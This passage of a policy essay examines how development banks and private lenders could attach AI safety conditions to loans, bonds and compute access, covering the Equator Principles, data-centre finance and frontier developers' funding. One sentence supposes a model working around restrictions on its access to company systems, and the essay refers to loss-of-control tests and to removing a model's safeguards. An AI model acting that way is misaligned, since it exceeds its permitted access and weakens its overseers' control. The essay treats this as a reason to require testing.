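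Under that reading, a test of triage software should cause no legal difficulty, because software that does not work wastes the loan. A ban on using an identity system to track protesters is more open to challenge, because a government could object that the Bank was taking the protesters' side. The Bank could reply that people will not register for a system they fear, and that a register missing millions of people cannot deliver pensions. Its case would be weaker if it refused a loan because it disapproved of the government's surveillance in general.

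EBRD has more freedom to openly consider how a government treats its opponents, because its founding agreement commits it to working in countries that apply the principles of multiparty democracy.

Dangerous capabilities raise a different problem, because if a model helped someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims might live outside the borrowing country, and the project itself could still succeed. The Bank could argue that a pandemic would be an economic disaster for all its members. But the United States and China are both large shareholders, and if the Bank approved one country's models and rejected the other's, the rejected country would accuse it of taking sides. The Bank would need tests that anyone could check, applied the same way to developers from both countries.

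### Shareholders want faster loans

Shareholders also want development banks to approve loans faster, which makes any new condition harder to add. In 2024 the G20 endorsed a plan for the banks to simplify and harmonise their procedures. The World Bank's president, Ajay Banga, set out to cut average project approval time from 19 months to 12. Shareholders that supported these changes might be reluctant to add an AI review to every loan.

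A disbursement condition would partly avoid this conflict because the board can approve the loan before the tests take place, so the Bank's approval figures wouldn't suffer. But the borrower would still have to wait for some of its money, and the borrower decides whether to look for funding elsewhere.

Lenders could save more time by accepting each other's tests. If ADB had already evaluated a triage product in the Philippines, the World Bank could require only a short trial in Ghana to check how the product handles local languages, equipment and diseases. Lenders could also exempt low-risk systems, such as software for transcribing meetings. Both changes fit the shareholders' plans and would give borrowers less reason to look for money elsewhere.

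### Computing power in return for commitments

A lender could also keep its conditions and offer borrowers more in return. Many universities and hospitals in poorer countries cannot afford much computing power, and a lender could give them access to it if their governments agreed to test AI systems and report incidents.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a well-known precedent. Countries without nuclear weapons that joined promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, the treaty supports their access to peaceful nuclear technology. The bargain has worked imperfectly, but it gave countries a benefit for joining as well as a penalty for staying out.

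The United States has made similar deals over AI, mainly to protect its technology. In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, under an agreement that included security commitments to both countries' governments. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have given some data-centre operators easier access to advanced chips if they met security standards. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before most of it took effect. These cases suggest companies will accept demanding terms to get scarce chips. They are weaker evidence that a health ministry would accept AI evaluations, because a ministry can often get by with modest computing power from an ordinary cloud provider.

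In the earlier calculation, computing time worth $3 million a year would add about $23 million to the value of the loan over ten years. The government could then tolerate nearly another year of delay before seeking money elsewhere. But a ministry with no staff to use the computing time would value it at much less than the lender paid.

A lender can enforce conditions much more easily with computing time than with money, because it can stop renewing access to a cloud service at any point but cannot easily take back a loan it has already paid out. This is true only if the lender provides access over the internet. Once it has shipped chips to a data centre in the borrowing country, they are about as hard to take back as money already lent.

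Some governments would also be wary of computing that could be cut off, especially by a foreign state. A hospital that ran its triage system on the donated computers could lose the system because a different ministry failed to file an incident report. The lender could avoid this by offering the computing for research and training and keeping essential services on a separate contract. It would also need to restrict how the computers were used, since computers that help a university study malaria could also help someone remove a model's safeguards.

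## Could the conditions reach frontier developers through private lenders?

Development lenders supply very little of the funding for the most capable AI models, so their loan conditions rarely reach frontier developers directly. Their environmental and social rules did spread to private banks through a voluntary code called the Equator Principles. An AI standard could reach some data centres the same way, but the code doesn't apply to the shares and ordinary company bonds that fund much of frontier AI.

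### Who pays for frontier AI?

A frontier developer can fund itself by selling shares, spending its revenue or borrowing, or it can rent computers from a cloud company that has borrowed to buy them. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company needs before it sells shares to the American public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and held $131 billion. It had also committed to about $800 billion of computing, six times its cash, so most of the money must come from future revenue or new finance.

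Suppliers provide some of the finance. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom, a chip company, covers Anthropic's chip rent through $42 billion of notes, a form of debt. The interest is added to the debt instead of falling due in cash.

The big cloud companies are also borrowing, because some now spend more than they earn. In the quarter that ended in September, Amazon's operations brought in $42.4 billion, and the company spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, according to *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026). That spending is more than IFC committed in the whole year to June 2025.

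| Money | Amount |
|---|---|
| ADB's expected commitments, yearly average for 2027 to 2029 | About $35 billion |
| IFC's commitments, year to June 2025 | More than $71 billion |
| Anthropic's cash, October 2026 | $131 billion |
| Debt issued for advanced computing in 2026, up to October | More than $680 billion |
| Future leases, guarantees and purchase commitments of seven large technology companies | More than $3 trillion |

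*The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the last two figures, which come from the US Federal Reserve. The $3 trillion is not debt, and much of it will fall due over many years. But the borrowing alone is more than six times what IFC and ADB together commit in a year, and nearly all of their money goes to things other than AI.

Some of the debt belongs to companies that own a single project. In October 2025 Meta and funds managed by Blue Owl, an investment firm, set up a joint company to build the Hyperion data centre in Louisiana for about $27 billion. Meta rents the site and guarantees part of its value in case Meta leaves early. Arrangements like this let a strong company support a weaker borrower without immediately adding the debt to its own balance sheet. The Federal Reserve found that life insurers, high-yield bond funds and private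 debt funds hold the riskier parts of data-centre debt. Michael Barr, one of its governors, warned that "it is hard to know where risk resides". A campaigner who wanted a lender to ask about model safety would also find it hard to know which lenders hold the debt.

### Mistral and the European gigafactories

Public money does reach a few developers. Bpifrance, France's public investment bank, has invested in Mistral, a French company that trains large models, although Mistral's best models have usually trailed the strongest American ones. An investor can negotiate safety terms when a company needs its money, but a small shareholder has little power to add them later.

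The European Union's planned AI gigafactories may offer a better opportunity to set safety conditions. These are large computing centres for training advanced models, built with public and private money. The EIB agreed in December 2025 to support their financing. Unlike the owner of an ordinary data centre, a gigafactory's backers know from the start that it will be used to train large models, so they could require users to evaluate those models before receiving more computing time. The EIB could also set this condition before construction begins. The condition would still apply only to developers that chose to use the site, and the largest American companies have their own computing centres.

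### How IFC's rules reached private banks

In June 2003 ten banks, including Citigroup, Barclays and Royal Bank of Scotland, adopted the Equator Principles. They promised to apply IFC's environmental and social rules when they financed large projects such as dams and pipelines. Campaigners had been criticising banks over such projects, but a bank that was alone in asking for an expensive assessment risked losing the client to a competitor. The banks switched to IFC's Performance Standards after these appeared in 2006.

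Under the Principles, a bank assigns each project to category A, B or C by risk. The client assesses the likely harm and writes a management plan, and an independent consultant reviews the riskier projects. The bank then includes the client's promises in the loan agreement as covenants.

The Principles spread partly because banks share large loans. If a signatory joins a group of lenders, the project usually has to meet the Principles even if the other lenders haven't signed them. *Self-regulation in sustainable finance* (Contreras, Bos and Kleimeier, 2019) found that banks were more likely to sign after lending alongside signatories.

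IFC's *Sustainability*, a chapter of its 2024 annual report, puts the number of signatories at nearly 130. IFC also estimates that its standards influenced $4.5 trillion of finance in emerging markets over a decade, according to Devex's *IFC standards review is chance for more responsible global finance*. "Influenced" is a vague term, and IFC was describing its own work. Even so, the estimate averages $450 billion a year, about six times what IFC itself now commits annually, which explains why someone who wanted AI rules in private finance might start with IFC.

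### The record of the Equator Principles

Signatories apply the Equator Principles to project finance when a project costs at least $10 million, and to some project-related corporate loans, bridge loans and refinancing. BankTrack's *Tracking the Equator Principles* (2026) gives $50 million as an example of the commitment at which a corporate loan is covered. The Principles do not cover general company bonds or shares.

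In "Designated Countries", which are high-income OECD members, signatory banks mainly check projects against local law instead of IFC's standards. Equator Principles, the signatories' association, explains that banks use OECD membership and high income as a proxy for how well each of these countries protects people and nature, and make no assessment of their own. The proxy is reasonable for river pollution in Canada but works less well for AI, because a country can have strict rules on pollution and almost none on dangerous models.

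Banks' own figures suggest that they use the system. Standard Chartered's *Equator Principles reporting* lists 70 project finance deals for 2025, 29 of them in Designated Countries. An independent consultant reviewed 49 of the 70, including all 13 in the highest-risk category. NatWest Group's *Equator Principles* lists 45 deals, up from 28 in 2024, all in Europe or the United States. None was a project-related corporate loan.

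These counts show that banks sort and review projects, but not whether the reviews protected anyone. Many project names stay secret because banks need a client's consent to publish them. The Principles have no central complaints body. The association promised in 2019 to consider one, but BankTrack reports that the association's chair has since ruled it out. People harmed by a project can complain only to the company or the bank, unless a lender such as IFC is also involved.

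In 2020 BankTrack examined 37 projects in risky sectors such as oil, mining and hydropower. In 24 of them it found no evidence of at least one of two basic requirements, a process for consulting local people and a way for them to complain. In 16 of those it found evidence of neither. BankTrack campaigns against many of these projects and chose sectors where problems are likely, so the figures don't represent all lending under the Equator Principles. But local people would struggle to use a complaints process that researchers looking for it could not find.

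Membership of the Equator Principles has fallen from 138 to 126. Citi, one of the founders, left in 2024 along with Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo, when American banks were under pressure over "woke capitalism" (The Daily Climate's *US financial giants pull out of environmental standards initiative*). Nordea left in April 2026, though it says it still considers environmental and social criteria in project finance (Net Zero Investor's *Nordea exits environmental project finance network*). Others have joined, including Commerzbank and the export credit arm of Bpifrance in 2025 and a Swedish export credit agency in September 2026 (Equator Principles (2026)). The departures matter more for AI than their number would imply, because the biggest American banks arrange much of the lending for American data centres.

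Researchers have found it hard to show that signing changed what banks finance. *Banking on the Equator* (Scholtens and Dam, 2007) found that signatories had stronger social and environmental policies than other banks, but careful banks may have been more willing to sign. A better test would compare each bank's loans before and after it signed with those of similar banks that never did, and then check what happened at the projects, but patchy disclosure makes this difficult.

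### What the banks ask of data centres

In May 2026 the association published guidance, written with the engineering firm Arup, for banks that finance data centres. Equator Principles (2026) covers electricity, water, noise, waste and emissions in detail. It advises banks to assume that a data centre's risks may be significant until the client shows otherwise.

The guidance's treatment of tenants is more useful for AI. A landlord may not control the tenant's computers, which use most of the electricity. Under the guidance, banks should still consider the tenant by asking what the landlord can influence, whether the lease includes environmental duties, and who checks compliance. A bank could ask the same questions about the models a tenant trains and write the answers into the same lease.

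The guidance does not go that far. A short section on data use mentions privacy, surveillance and freedom of expression, but notes that data-centre operators typically do not control what others do with digital services. It leaves restrictions on a data centre's intended purpose to each bank's own exclusion list. The guidance also creates no new requirements, so a signatory could ignore even these issues without breaching the Principles.

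If IFC added AI to its Performance Standards in the current review, signatories would still apply the new rules mainly in poorer countries. A data centre in Texas would need to meet only American law, and the rules would still not cover a bond issue by Amazon. Investment-grade bonds, which are issued by companies with strong credit, account for about $368 billion of this year's AI borrowing, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). That is more than half of even the highest estimate of the total.

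The association began a review of the Principles in 2024 but has published no timetable. To reach frontier developers, the revised Principles would have to cover general loans to those companies and apply the AI rules in every country. Banks accepted IFC's rules in 2003 partly because IFC had a finished text and years of experience with it. Lenders have no equivalent text for dangerous AI capabilities, and IFC has no record of testing for them.

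### A loan for a building and a loan to a developer

The owner of a data centre can promise its lenders a finished building, reliable power and enough cooling water, but it can't promise that a tenant's model won't help someone make a biological weapon.

A developer can make promises about its models. Suppose several banks agree to lend a frontier developer $10 billion in five equal payments. In plain words, their agreement could include these terms:

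> (1) Before the developer releases a new model, or lets its own staff use it widely, an evaluator approved by the lenders tests it for dangerous capabilities and for signs that people could lose control of it. (2) The evaluator reports to the developer and to a specialist who works for the lenders. The lenders learn only whether the developer completed the tests and dealt with the findings. (3) When the developer sends an incident report to a government, it sends the same report to the specialist that day. (4) The developer gives 60 days' notice before it weakens its published safety policy. (5) If the developer breaks one of these promises, it cannot draw the next payment until it has fixed the breach.

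The first term covers staff use because a model can cause harm before its release, for instance by working around restrictions on its access to company systems. The second keeps dangerous details from spreading through dozens of banks. The fifth avoids a remedy so severe that nobody would use it, since lenders that demanded $10 billion back over a late test might bankrupt the developer and lose their own money.

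Bonds would need a different remedy, because investors hand over all the money on the first day. They can demand early repayment after a serious breach, but usually only if the holders of at least a quarter of the bonds agree. An interest penalty would be simpler. Enel, an Italian power company, sold bonds that cost it an extra quarter of a percentage point in interest if it missed its climate targets, and it had to pay after missing one for 2023. On a $10 billion bond, the same penalty for a missed AI evaluation would cost the developer $25 million a year. A developer that expected to earn more than that from an early release might accept the penalty.

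### What private contracts already contain

Investors already attach conditions to the money they give developers, though the best-known ones are commercial. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. This works much like a disbursement condition, and the same kind of clause could require a completed safety evaluation. The revenue targets themselves may work against safety, since a developer that is short of its target has a reason to release a model sooner.

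OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with Microsoft came closer to an AI evaluation. If OpenAI declared that it had built artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as capable as people at most valuable work, an independent expert panel would have to verify the claim. The panel was meant to settle commercial rights, not to assess the system's safety, but the clause shows that a developer and its largest backer could agree to let outsiders judge a model's capabilities.

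OpenAI also accepted safety terms that month because it needed approval for a new corporate structure. Delay would have been expensive, since SoftBank, a Japanese investor, could cut its planned investment by $10 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had the power to challenge the restructuring, asked for the safety terms. OpenAI agreed with them that a safety committee would keep its authority to stop the release of a model.

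Insurers have begun to write terms about AI too. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI in January 2026. An exclusion leaves the loss with the customer, which gives the customer some reason to be careful but doesn't require any testing. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, has a more promising approach: it links insurance for AI agents to audits against its own standard. Its insurance is aimed at businesses that sell or use agents. Covering a catastrophe caused by a frontier model would require far more capital.

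Some unpublished loan agreements may contain safety terms too, and most contain a general promise to obey the law. A developer that seriously broke an AI law could therefore breach its loan agreement even if the agreement never mentioned AI.

### What would a covenant add to the law?

Frontier developers already have duties under European and American law, and six companies have accepted further commitments in an accord with the White House.

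| Rule | Main duties | If a company breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, protect models from theft, report serious incidents | Fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents | Penalty of up to $1 million for each violation |
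| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | Penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | Internal controls and monitoring, independent audits, board oversight | No legal penalty |
| Loan covenant | Whatever the lender and developer agree | Lender can withhold money or charge more interest |

President Trump and the six companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026. It is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The parties called it "morally binding" and left room for Congress to legislate later (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

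Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until 31 December to form safety teams and hire outside auditors, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The first auditors may therefore start work before the standards they should audit against are settled. The companies will also choose and pay their auditors, as Vale did before the dam at Brumadinho collapsed.

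A covenant could fix some of these weaknesses. Lenders could insist on approving the auditor, and could make the accord enforceable by adding a single sentence that treats a broken commitment as a breach of the loan. They wouldn't have to design a safety standard of their own. The developer would find it awkward to refuse to guarantee something it had already promised the president.

Breaching a covenant could also cost a developer more than an American fine. A $1 million penalty would hardly matter to a company with $131 billion in cash, but a delay in receiving a $2 billion loan payment might. The EU's fines can be much larger. A fine of 3 percent of worldwide turnover would be $1.5 billion for a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, so a covenant would add little deterrence in Europe unless regulators were slow to act.

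Laws still reach further than loan covenants because they also bind developers that never borrow. Regulators answer to the public and can demand documents that a lender has no right to see, while lenders answer to their investors and can waive a covenant in private, often for a fee. A government that can pass and enforce a good law should not rely on lenders instead. Covenants would be most useful where there is no law, where fines are trivial, or where developers have made only voluntary promises.

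### Would private lenders ask?

Lenders have some reason to care about safety. Unlike a shareholder, a lender earns no more than its interest however well a risky model does, and it can lose everything it lent. A serious accident could lead to lawsuits, a ban on the model or the loss of customers, any of which might leave the developer unable to repay.

Suppose a bank expects to earn $200 million a year on a $10 billion loan, after all costs except losses from safety failures. It thinks there is a 0.3 percent chance each year of a safety failure that wipes out the loan, and that independent tests would cut this to 0.1 percent. The tests would reduce its expected loss from $30 million a year to $10 million and raise its expected profit from $170 million to $190 million, so the bank should ask for them.

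On these figures, however, the bank should ask for the tests only if the chance of losing the developer to another bank is below about one in ten. If the same failure would cost society $500 billion, the tests would be worth $1 billion a year to the public, fifty times what they are worth to the bank. A self-interested bank will therefore demand less safety than the public needs, even if it understands the risk perfectly.

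Guarantees weaken the lender's interest further. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese account of the Federal Reserve's findings, reports that chipmakers often guarantee a minimum resale value for the chips that AI developers pledge as security. A lender with such a guarantee can recover money from the chips even if the developer fails. The protection would be less reliable after an accident that led governments to restrict AI everywhere, because the chips and the chipmaker would lose value together.

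Some financiers, including Google and Broadcom, are also suppliers. They benefit when Anthropic buys more computing, so they have less reason than an ordinary bank to attach terms that might slow the company down. Shareholders may not have much say either. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to keep control through a special class of share, which would leave outside investors dependent on the terms they negotiated before investing.

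Lenders are nervous about AI, though mostly for financial reasons. In the Federal Reserve's autumn survey of 23 contacts in finance, 87 percent named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50 percent in the previous survey. Their concerns include share prices, cyberattacks and complicated debt. Investors are asking for higher returns from the big technology companies (The Straits Times, *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets*, 2026). Matt Brill, who manages corporate bond investments at Invesco, argues in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (2026) that credit may determine the pace of AI development.

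If credit becomes scarce, lenders will be able to set stricter terms. They would have the most power over companies that depend on debt, such as data-centre builders and smaller cloud firms, and the least over a developer with $131 billion in the bank. They will probably use that power to get higher interest and better collateral unless someone gives them a reason to ask about AI models.

A shared standard would reduce banks' fear of losing deals, as it did for the ten banks in 2003. It might also suit developers, because a condition that applied to every large borrower would not put one developer behind its rivals. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down alone but might if the whole industry did. Banks that agreed on such terms together could be accused of acting as a cartel, so they would be safer adopting a standard written by a government or an independent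 body. Public lenders could start by using the standard for the gigafactories, where private banks would have to accept the same terms to share in the loan.
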